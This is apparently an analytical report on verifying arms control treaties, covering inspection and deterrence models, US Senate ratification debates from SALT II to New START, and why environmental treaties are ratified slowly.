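With the same 2 per cent chance of finding each hidden warhead as in the missile example, inspectors have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the fifty, whatever the legal limit is. If *L* is 6 and the fifty are worth only 1 to a state with 1,550 others, the threshold is 0.14 and the inspectors easily deter it from cheating. If the fifty are worth 20 to a state with 100 others, the threshold rises to 0.77, and inspectors would need about a 3 per cent chance of finding each warhead to deter it. If further cuts made just ten hidden warheads worth 20, they would need about a 14 per cent chance of finding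 each one.

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told senators that a would-be cheater faced a "double bind". Cheating small enough to go undetected would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to affect the military balance would be detected in time for a response. This argument is convincing when each side has thousands of warheads, because a force large enough to affect the balance would be hard to hide. It is much less convincing at very low limits, where even a force small enough to hide might affect the balance.

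Wiesner had drawn the same conclusion about the need for inspection. A graph he published in 1961, now usually called Wiesner's curve, shows the number of legal weapons falling over time to a minimum. As the number falls, each side can accept less uncertainty, so inspection has to increase. The graph has no units, and it can't be used to work out how many inspectors a particular treaty needs.

His Daedalus article explains why he would have stopped short of zero, at least at first. He reported that physical evidence of past production could leave between 50 and 500 large nuclear weapons unaccounted for. He therefore argued that each side should keep a deterrent force, perhaps 200 to 500 missiles at first, and reduce it as inspection improved. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy on it while it was still armed, and the West feared hidden Soviet weapons. Keeping large forces would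 also address these fears by letting both sides begin with modest inspections.

He also showed that the share of hidden weapons is only a rough guide to the danger. By his calculation, an attacker would need 1,000 missiles, accurate to about a mile, for a 90 per cent chance of reducing a force of 200 well-protected missiles to ten. Inspectors could notice a build-up on that scale without searching very hard. Fifty hidden warheads, each with an even chance of destroying a missile, would leave at least 75 of a rival's 100 missiles intact on average. Wiesner warned that such results depend heavily on the accuracy assumed, which changes as missiles improve. Still, a state can tolerate more uncertainty if its weapons can survive an attack.

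Krass thinks the curve is almost certainly wrong as a general description. Arsenals grew substantially after 1961, so the curve implies that the demand for verification should have fallen, but it became stricter. Politicians also react to absolute numbers, not just proportions. A 1980s proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives would have treated verification as adequate if it could reliably detect secret production above 10 per cent of the US stockpile over ten years. That averages 1 per cent a year, which was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown warned that any president who accepted that many illegal bombs a year would probably find himself on the front page of the *New York Times*.

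The more basic objection is that Wiesner held distrust constant. Krass cites an early critic who argued that continued disarmament would change how states regarded one another, and experiments in which people who had cooperated before trusted each other more in later contests. Experiments on individuals are weak evidence about nuclear rivals, but the criticism is reasonable, and it makes the curve a less reliable forecast of what governments will demand. Even so, a hidden weapon is worth more when there are few legal ones, and governments that trusted each other slightly more might still find that hard to ignore.

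### Inspectors and cheaters who anticipate each other

The simple model treats *P* as fixed, but inspectors can choose when and where to look, and a cheater can try to guess their choice. Game theorists have studied this contest. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analysed when an arms control agreement is desirable and what can sustain it without an outside enforcer. He found several paradoxes, including that better verification technology will be used less often.

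The chance of detecting a violation is the chance that inspectors visit multiplied by the chance that a visit uncovers it. If detection must be 40 per cent likely to deter cheating, inspectors whose visits catch half of all violations have to come 80 per cent of the time. If better equipment lets them catch 80 per cent, they have to come only half the time. A drop in inspections may therefore reflect better technology rather than neglect.

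Inspectors also have to keep coming when they find nothing. If visits are expensive and nobody seems to be cheating, a government will be tempted to stop them, which makes cheating attractive again. When neither side can commit to a policy in advance, the usual result in such games is occasional inspection and occasional cheating. A treaty can avoid this by fixing a yearly number of visits that keeps *P* above the threshold even when inspectors are finding nothing.

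The timing of visits matters too. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote an early game-theoretic study of inspection by sampling in 1962. In a simple example of this kind of problem, inspectors can make one visit in two periods and are certain to catch any violation in the period they visit. The other side can cheat once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if it is caught. If the inspectors always visit in the first period, it will wait and cheat safely in the second. Their best plan is to visit in the first period only a third of the time, which cuts the cheater's average gain from 1 to a third. They usually wait because the visit deters cheating only until they have used it.

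An international agency must also divide its inspectors among many states. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses game theory to look for a rational basis for that division, mainly for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Suppose one state is deterred only if the probability of detection exceeds 0.4, another only if it exceeds 0.1, and the agency can achieve probabilities that add up to 0.6. An even split of 0.3 each deters only the second state, but 0.45 for the first and 0.15 for the second deters both.

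However, Dorn and Scott note that agencies that concentrate on suspect states risk accusations of discrimination. They recommend that an agency inspect every party equally at first and investigate one more closely only when there is credible evidence of a violation. This is easier to defend politically, but it may leave the state most tempted to cheat with too little inspection until it has already begun.

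These calculations also require inspectors to know what cheating is worth to someone else. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, describes an earlier version of the game in which the evidence of cheating was unreliable but each side knew the other's gains and losses. He then considers what to do when one side is unsure of them. One approach is to aim for "excess deterrence", a margin of safety. For example, if *L* is 6 but *G* might be anywhere between 4 and 9, a cautious inspector would plan for a *G* of 9, which makes the threshold 0.6 instead of 0.4.

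Krass considers game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because analysts must simplify so much to solve the equations. He is right that no government could use such a model to calculate the correct number of inspections. But some of the lessons, such as the benefit of keeping an inspection in reserve, do not depend on exact numbers, so a negotiator could use them without believing any particular value of *G*.

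### After detection

Detection deters cheating only if it has bad consequences for the cheater. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the response.

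If the other parties respond to a detected violation with probability *r*, and the cheater keeps its gain when they do not, then in the simple model *P* times *r* must be at least *G*/(*G* + *L*) to deter cheating. With a threshold of 0.4 and a 50% chance of a response, *P* must be at least 0.8. If *r* is below 0.4, even perfect detection will not deter cheating. Doubling the chance of a response helps as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it may be cheaper.

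Deterrence also depends on the kind of response. Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. He summed up the cheater's view of restorative measures as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the model, restorative measures make *L* equal to 0 and the threshold equal to 1, so cheating benefits the violator at any detection probability below 1. Punitive measures would deter better, but they require what he called a double sacrifice, since the injured states must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

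Iklé doubted that governments would do this. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought world opinion would fade too quickly to be of much use. An injured government might also not want to put its other policies at risk by responding. For some weapons, even a restorative response is unlikely. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts did not expect it to rebuild them in reply to Russian violations.

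Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s supports Iklé's argument. The UN Secretary-General verified that Iraq had violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but as Dorn and Scott point out, the major powers were arming Iraq at the time. Thus *P* was effectively 1 while *r* was close to 0. Dorn and Scott add that very few disarmament treaties specify penalties, so a potential violator often has to guess how the other parties would respond.

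Roberts found that governments had many more ways of responding to violations in 2001 than in 1961. They had set up commissions to deal with disputes and gained experience with sanctions, and the UN Security Council had begun helping to enforce several treaties. But he found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council at first agreed on disarming Iraq, but it later divided as some members put trade with Iraq first and came to suspect American motives. Treaties with many members are particularly weak at responding to violations, because a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

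North Korea is a harder case to judge. In 1994 the United States threatened it with sanctions, and the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, believed the threat had helped change its mind. But the agreement that followed promised North Korea two nuclear power stations and thousands of tonnes of oil in return for freezing its programme. A state that expects compensation for stopping may see *L* as small or even negative, in which case better detection cannot deter it. The deal may still have been sensible, since Roberts reports that many people saw war as the only alternative.

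Later events complicated his verdict on both countries. American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The earlier inspections and sanctions had therefore probably achieved more than they seemed to have in 2001, and the invasion was largely a response to a false alarm. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

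## How has the US Senate judged whether arms treaties can be verified?

Presidents have assured the US Senate that verification of arms treaties would be "adequate" or, from the 1980s, "effective", and senators have argued over whether it would be. The Senate has never set a minimum probability of detecting violations. Senators disagreed more about how much an undetected violation would matter than about what satellites could detect. Several treaties succeeded or failed for reasons largely unrelated to verification.

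### From "adequate" to "effective"

The SALT I agreements of 1972, the first on strategic arms, relied on satellites and other national technical means for verification, with no inspectors. In a declassified paper released by the agency that runs American spy satellites (NRO, 2025), an official described the verification measures of 1972 and 1974 as those "deemed adequate", a judgment based largely on experience in the late 1960s.

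In the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act Amendments of 1977*, Congress declared adequate verification an indispensable part of any arms control agreement, but it did not define "adequate". The act required the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to report how far existing technical means could verify each element of a significant proposal. The director had to assume that the other side would use every form of concealment that the agreement did not expressly prohibit, and that it might change its usual practices to hinder monitoring. For example, an analyst who recognised missile sites by the fences the Soviet army put around them had to assume that the army might stop building fences.

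In 1979, Harold Brown told senators that verification was adequate if the United States could identify evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond sufficiently.

The Reagan administration thought its predecessors had been too lenient and promised "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union under both Nixon and Reagan, defined the term at the hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes him as saying that if the other side exceeded the limits in "any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

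Nitze's test is nearly the same as Brown's. Both cover only violations large enough to matter, and both require enough warning to respond. Nitze was more explicit that the response must take away the violator's gain, but a response that failed to do so would hardly have been "sufficient" in Brown's sense. The wording became clearly stricter only in 1992, when Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the START hearings and added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

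In 1999 Congress deleted the word "adequately" from the law. Under the current version, *Verification of compliance* in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State reports the degree to which an agreement can be verified, still assuming the worst about concealment. Senators must decide for themselves what degree is enough.

The INF Treaty was the first to let American inspectors onto Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). In early 1987, the Reagan administration had proposed going much further, with short-notice inspections of almost any suspicious site in either country. This demand had no drawback for the United States while the Soviet government was refusing it. When the Soviet government accepted the principle that summer, the administration backed away. Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American weapons plants and intelligence facilities, and the agencies and companies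 that ran them objected. The final treaty limited short-notice inspections to sites on an agreed list.

### Five treaties, four votes

The table shows what happened to the five treaties that produced the main debates. The number of votes needed varies because the two-thirds rule counts only senators who are present and voting.

| Treaty | Final vote | For–against | Needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
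| SALT II | None | – | – | – |
| INF Treaty | 27 May 1988 | 93–5 | 66 | 27 to spare |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 7 to spare |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 18 short |
| New START | 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 6 to spare |

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited each side's long-range missiles and bombers and set a tighter limit on missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiators designed it around what satellites could see. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the treaty treated every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. It also banned both sides from encrypting the radio signals from their missile tests if that would impede verification.

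Critics complained that this left the Soviet Union to decide which signals mattered. The revolution in Iran had also just deprived the United States of its listening posts there, which had monitored Soviet missile tests. Brown relied on his "double bind" argument and expected the United States to recover enough of the lost capability within about a year.

*SALT I Revisited* (1979), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, raised the different problem of how to define a heavy missile. During the SALT I negotiations, the Americans proposed that any missile with a volume above 79 cubic metres should count as heavy. The Soviet side refused, saying that both governments knew the difference between light and heavy missiles. The Americans then announced their own definition, which did not bind the Soviet Union. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-19,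 which was over 60 per cent larger than the light missile it replaced. Better satellites would not have helped, because the Americans could already see the SS-19 but had no agreed definition to judge it against.

Henry Kissinger assured Congress in 1972 that any country that circumvented the agreement would endanger its whole relationship with the other. The Heritage Foundation replied that an administration that wanted arms control enough to start negotiations would be reluctant to abandon a treaty over what it could call "minor violations". The later American response to the Krasnoyarsk radar fits that prediction.

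The Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II by nine votes to six, but Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Heritage Foundation's later paper *The Verification Issue* maintained that doubts about verification had helped to doom the treaty. They may have, but because the full Senate never voted, we can't separate their effect from that of the invasion and the hostage crisis in Iran.

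### The INF Treaty and the missiles nobody declared

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, since any missile seen in the field is a violation. The main worry was that the Soviet Union would keep a secret stock of SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each. The Soviet Union declared about 650 SS-20s, but some American intelligence estimates were considerably higher.

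Senator Jesse Helms proposed that the United States should not complete ratification until the president had certified that the Soviet figures for the SS-20 were accurate. No president could have done this with confidence, and the Senate set the amendment aside by 81 votes to 13, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Senator Malcolm Wallop worried that the Soviet Union could disguise banned missiles, because the treaty let it go on building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. He proposed prohibiting stages that resembled those of a banned missile or could be exchanged with them, but lost by 68 votes to 26, also according to Voteview. The treaty instead dealt with the resemblance by stationing American inspectors at the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could use a scanner to see inside departing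 missiles.

The Senate's five-month examination was still useful because it exposed flaws that the administration had not noticed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva to meet his Soviet counterpart and settle questions raised by the Armed Services and Intelligence committees. The Senate then approved the treaty without changing its text, in a vote recorded in Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*.

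One of the fiercest disputes over the INF Treaty was about interpretation rather than verification. Senators wanted a condition to stop presidents from reinterpreting a treaty after the Senate had approved it. The Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, called that issue more important than the treaty itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. Reagan's reputation for distrusting Moscow probably also reassured Republicans.

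The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. In 1993 the US government listed six kinds of Soviet violation. For example, two missiles of another banned type were still at a base after they should have been removed, and for ten days in March 1990 Soviet officials refused to allow the Votkinsk scanner to be used on departing missiles. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributed most of the problems to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and considered none militarily significant.

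In a seventh, more troubling case, the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The United States learned of the missiles only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on elimination. Hafemeister points out that the Americans had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles they controlled jointly with West Germany.

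The 72 missiles amounted to about 4 per cent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed, so the treaty probably still met Nitze's test, but the monitoring did not work well. Critics were right to fear a hidden stock, although the missiles were of a different type and in different countries than they had feared.

### One ton of chemical agent

Monitoring a ban on chemical weapons is harder, because many ordinary chemical plants could produce small amounts of a weapon. James Woolsey said as director of central intelligence that he could not claim "high confidence" of detecting small-scale cheating. Spring (1997) used this statement in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* to argue against ratification.

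The treaty first came close to a vote in 1996, when Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, called for high confidence in verification. In the Congressional Record (1996), the official transcript of debates, a supporter of the treaty replied by restating Nitze's test. He argued that Dole knew well that high confidence of detecting every kind of violation was impossible. The Senate put off the vote.

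In 1997 opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention proposed Condition 33, which would have barred ratification until the president certified high confidence that the United States could detect, within a year, the illegal production or storage of a single metric ton of chemical agent. A supporter of the treaty said the day before the vote that no president would ever be able to certify this (Congressional Record, 1997). He conceded that a determined country could probably hide a small programme, but claimed high confidence of detecting one that gave it a real battlefield capability.

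He used military evidence to argue that a ton was the wrong threshold. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war. Studies for the Defense Department had found that seriously disrupting American supply lines would take several hundred to a thousand tons. An army also needs munitions, storage and trained troops to use the chemicals, and each of these gives monitors something else to find. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, declined to name a significant quantity because it depended on the weather, the terrain and the target's defences. He accepted that a single ton might have a real political effect, especially if terrorists used it on unprotected people.

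This was the weak point in the supporters' case, since a standard based on battlefield effects leaves out civilians. But the ton would have been no easier to find without the treaty, and in many countries it would have been legal. The United States was also destroying its own chemical weapons whether it joined or not, so it was giving up very little in exchange for the other parties' promises and could accept some undetected cheating. Another senator argued in the Congressional Record that it had been legitimate to worry about even minor violations when Soviet cheating could threaten the country's survival, but that treaties now had to suit present interests.

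The Senate struck out Condition 33 and approved the convention the next day. Other considerations also influenced the vote. Opponents feared that two of the convention's articles would oblige the United States to share technology with hostile states, and that inspectors would steal trade secrets. On the other side, American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions from 29 April if the country stayed out, and all the Joint Chiefs supported ratification, according to the Congressional Record.

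Some senators wanted strict inspections abroad but were less willing to accept them at home. One condition that the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports the concern that such restrictions undermine confidence in inspections and give other countries an excuse to impose their own.

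### A ban on every nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. Its designers intended the international monitoring network to detect explosions of about one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Critics objected that smaller tests could escape notice, and that a country could muffle a larger one by setting it off in a big underground cavern. Supporters pointed to on-site inspections, which the treaty allows when other means cannot explain a suspicious event. They also doubted that tests too small to detect would be much help in developing new weapons.

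The treaty would have failed under a standard of strict compliance with near-certain detection. Under Nitze's standard, the answer depends on whether very small nuclear tests are militarily significant, and experts disagreed about that. Critics could reasonably argue that Russia, with its long experience, might learn something useful from tests that the United States had given up.

An earlier dispute had shown that analysts could also infer violations that had not happened. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the question, writes that the answer depended on a correction for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet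 Union with a "likely" violation. The US government withdrew the charge in 1990, after Americans had taken measurements at the Soviet site in 1988. Hafemeister thinks the accusation was political and meant to ease pressure for a complete test ban. He had argued against the charge and lost, but the 1988 measurements supported him.

Clinton submitted the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1997, but Helms, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to act on it for two years. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then suddenly scheduled a vote. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1999) observed that a majority party can hold a vote when the count looks favourable. According to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), leaders of both parties tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but their talks broke down on the day of the vote.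 Only four Republicans voted in favour. Because Robert Byrd voted "present", only 99 votes counted and 66 would have been enough, although the USIS Washington File gave the requirement as 67, two thirds of the whole Senate.

Better verification would probably not have won the treaty the 18 votes it lacked. Many opponents believed that the United States needed to test its own weapons to keep them reliable, and no monitoring network could have addressed that concern. One senator argued in the Congressional Record that the treaty amounted to unilateral disarmament and could not stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Joseph Biden claimed in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) that the vote was really about ending arms control altogether. Senators in 1999 had both real and spurious concerns about verification, and SIPRI, the Stockholm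 institute that published Krass's book, described the line between the two as "shifting and indistinct".

### New START and its conditions

New START allowed each side up to eighteen inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, said the United States could not reliably verify the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way, because of the inspections and because American forces could survive an attack.

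Both could be right. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly put one extra warhead on 40 of them. Ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An official who had to guarantee that Russia kept to the limit would not be satisfied with those odds, but 40 extra warheads would be under 3 per cent of the limit and would do little to threaten submarines at sea.

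The resolution of ratification in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) adopted the official standard almost word for word. Before the treaty entered into force, and every year afterwards, the president had to certify that monitoring was "effective" and would give "timely warning" if Russia prepared to exceed the limits. The president had to respond to a Russian violation only if it threatened American security. He then had to seek an urgent high-level meeting to bring Russia back into "full compliance" and report whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest.

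Other conditions had more to do with winning Republican votes. The president had to commit to modernising missiles, submarines and bombers, request money for two weapons facilities, and continue missile defence. Arms Control Today identifies the turning point as 16 November, when Senator Jon Kyl announced that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year because of unresolved issues, including modernisation. A Senate staff member said that the price of New START "just went up". BASIC (2010), a think tank, listed missile defence and relations with Russia among the main topics of the debate, with Kyl and John McCain both doubting that Russia would comply. Another opponent, in the Congressional Record, wanted time to close loopholes and called Russia an "untrustworthy partner". Kyl and McCain both voted against the treaty.

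### A banned missile and suspended inspections

Two later events tested the official standard. American inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Later that decade Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. US intelligence officials said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty permitted fixed-launcher tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and it did not cover missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres. Each test could therefore look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a banned missile.

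The United States noticed anyway, and the Obama administration raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Rose told the House Armed Services Committee in *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (2017) that two more years of diplomacy failed and that Russia refused to acknowledge that the missile existed. The United States even gave Russia the missile's designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). By early 2017 Russia had reportedly begun to deploy the missile.

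The United States therefore detected the violation more than two years before Russia deployed the missile. Nitze's test also required a response that would deny Russia the benefit of the violation, and the United States never found one. Before the treaty ended, a witness told the U.S. House of Representatives that violations were easier to expose and reverse while it was in force. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

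Inspections under New START ended while the treaty was still in force. Both sides stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty the following February and stopped sending data, although it promised to respect the limits. In its report for 2022, the State Department would not certify that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year, but it thought any excess had been small and did not threaten American security.

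New START probably still passed Nitze's test at that point, even without inspections, because the United States could see the missiles by satellite and its deterrent did not depend on an exact count. But confidence would have fallen each year as the last inspection data grew older. Russia's ability to stop the inspections turned out to be a more serious problem than any weakness in the inspections themselves, which senators had asked about in 2010. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

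### The critics' case

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, make the fullest case against trusting lenient standards. They would replace Reagan's slogan, "trust but verify", with "verify but still don't trust". They studied Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. The violator went ahead in all four cases, and the other side resolved the violation peacefully only in the Krasnoyarsk case.

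They argue that authoritarian governments are especially likely to cheat, and that a violator usually cares more about keeping its weapon than the other parties care about removing it. Britain and France, for example, were tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles by 1927. Improved relations don't justify relaxing verification, because they can deteriorate again, as they did with Russia. When the INF Treaty was new, ten years of inspections after the three-year period for destroying the missiles seemed ample. The United States announced that Russia had violated the treaty about thirteen years after the last inspection.

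Other evidence from the same treaties strengthens this case. The United States did not know about the undeclared SS-23 missiles until the country that owned them mentioned them. In 2018, Senator Bob Corker told a Senate hearing that there were significant problems with Russian compliance in three of four agreements. Military significance is also open to interpretation, so an administration that wants to keep a treaty can nearly always judge a violation insignificant. The Heritage Foundation described the Krasnoyarsk radar as one of the most serious Soviet violations and thought that such violations were often militarily significant, while Hafemeister thought the radar would not significantly help shoot down American missiles.

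The executive branch has also not been eager to weigh violations against compliance properly. In 1992 the Senate required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, who helped draft the requirement, found that the report contained about four pages on INF violations and a fifth of a page on compliance. Its overall judgement was a single sentence saying that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

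The critics are right that senators have paid too little attention to what happens after a violation is detected, but their best evidence gives little support to a demand for near-certain detection. When the ABM Treaty was signed, American officials thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal radar because they would almost certainly see it. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk anyway because it expected a response it could tolerate. Detection was nearly perfect for that radar and good enough for the 9M729 missile, but it didn't deter either violation.

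Koch and colleagues therefore recommend that, besides improving monitoring, the government first decide whether an agreement serves the national interest, then identify the likely violations and plan its responses before one occurs. A Senate that took this advice would ask for the response plan as well as an estimate of how likely violations are to be detected. The advice is sensible even though all four cases they selected involved cheating. They concede that this skews the results but add that agreements nobody ever violated are rare.

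### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

If governments matched verification to military significance, treaties on the most dangerous weapons would have the most demanding checks. Wan, Miars and colleagues tested this in *Trust but Quantify*, using 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database. They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features, giving the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors had. Another feature was whether inspections happened automatically.

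Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but with many exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

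Biological weapons could be as deadly as nuclear ones, but the convention that bans them has no inspectors. The Open Skies Treaty, which controls no weapons, scored higher on verification than the average high-risk agreement. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains such cases better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, while treaties with many members usually had weaker ones.

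This explanation fits the US–Soviet treaties but not the Iran deal, which ranks fourth although only Iran had to accept inspections. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose. They measure what an agreement provides on paper, whereas Nitze's test requires an estimate of the chance of catching a violation. High scores have not prevented agreements from collapsing, either. START I ran its full term, but the United States left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, and Russia had stopped New START's inspections years before the treaty expired.

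## What were the ratification debates over environmental agreements about?

Opponents of arms treaties usually warned that the other side would cheat, while opponents of environmental treaties more often complained about the cost to their own country. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the United States and 37 other countries agreed in principle to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, but the agreement could not bind the United States without the Senate's consent. According to GAO's *International Environment* (1999), a staff study by the audit office of Congress, critics objected mainly that the cuts could be costly for the American economy and also questioned how much they would do about climate change. Both objections would apply even if no country could hide its emissions.

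Worries about competitiveness are more closely related to verification, though they often arise for other reasons. Suppose a cement maker earns $5 on each tonne and a treaty adds $4 to its costs. If its foreign rivals bear the same cost, prices will probably rise and it will recover most of the money. If they don't, it may be left with $1. The rivals might avoid the cost by cheating, which inspectors could expose, or because the treaty sets no limit for their country. Kyoto set numerical targets for most developed countries and none for the rest. Dannenmaier and Cohen (2000), in *Promoting Meaningful Compliance with Climate Change Commitments*, warned that increases in one country could easily cancel out cuts in another, which even perfect verification of Kyoto would not have prevented when the increases came from countries without targets.

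### Why governments were slow to ratify

Two papers from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna, collected earlier explanations for slow ratification. *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process* (Spector and Korula, 1992) lists industry opposition, ministries' fears for their own programmes, parliaments' lack of time, and governments' lack of staff or money to carry out a treaty. Delay also gives opponents time to organise.

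*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) gives examples of disputes that arose from domestic concerns. The US Navy objected to restrictions on whaling, saying it needed whale oil for certain lubricants. Fish and game departments in American states and Canadian provinces opposed parts of the convention on trade in endangered species that would have restricted fur trappers. Finance officials disliked paying for international programmes with no visible benefit at home. A study of 81 United Nations treaties, published in 1971, found that some governments lacked the trained staff even to translate a treaty into their own language.

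Neither review of the earlier research lists doubts about other parties' compliance as a cause of delay. Where supervision comes up, governments feared being supervised themselves. Some objected to a human rights protocol because individuals could use it to file complaints against them. Korula reports that states unwilling to accept sanctions are just as wary of compulsory rulings by international courts. American senators showed a similar reluctance when they barred chemical weapons inspectors from sending samples abroad.

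The absence of cheating from these lists is only suggestive, because the researchers may not have asked about it. It may also reflect how little many of the treaties required, since a government that has given up almost nothing has no strong reason to worry about others cheating.

### Four years on average

Korula also measured how long 31 European parties (30 countries and the European Community) took to accept 61 multilateral environmental treaties adopted after 1972. The average was 4.2 years, ranging from 3.0 for the quickest party to 6.5 for the slowest. An earlier study by Spector found an average of 5.8 years for 33 agreements, spread over seven decades, on international rather than regional problems. Treaties on complex issues took longer in his sample. He thought treaties affecting business were probably slower too, because they gave companies a reason to form coalitions to block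 them.

Eastern European countries took an average of 4.1 years to ratify and the European Community's members 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Korula had expected communist governments to differ from democracies because their parliaments rubber-stamped decisions. She suggests that rival interests inside the communist bureaucracies caused as much delay as parliamentary debate did in the West. The five Nordic countries were clearly faster, averaging 3.5 years compared with 4.3 for the rest. Richer countries were also somewhat faster, but wealth accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation (a correlation of −0.34).

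Public opinion had a less obvious effect. Countries where more people were very concerned about climate change tended to ratify faster (a correlation of −0.49), but those where more people worried about their local drinking water tended to ratify more slowly (0.77). One of Korula's explanations is that local problems take up most of the public's limited attention. The opinion surveys covered only fourteen countries and the European Community, so a few unusual countries could have produced either result.

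The subject of the treaty mattered more than the type of government.

| Subject of treaty | Average years to acceptance |
|---|---|
| Air pollution and the ozone layer | 2.5 |
| Information exchange and technical cooperation | 3.7 |
| Nuclear and security issues | 3.9 |
| Conservation and protection | 4.1 |
| Restrictions on commerce and industry | 4.1 |
| River and marine pollution | 5.2 |

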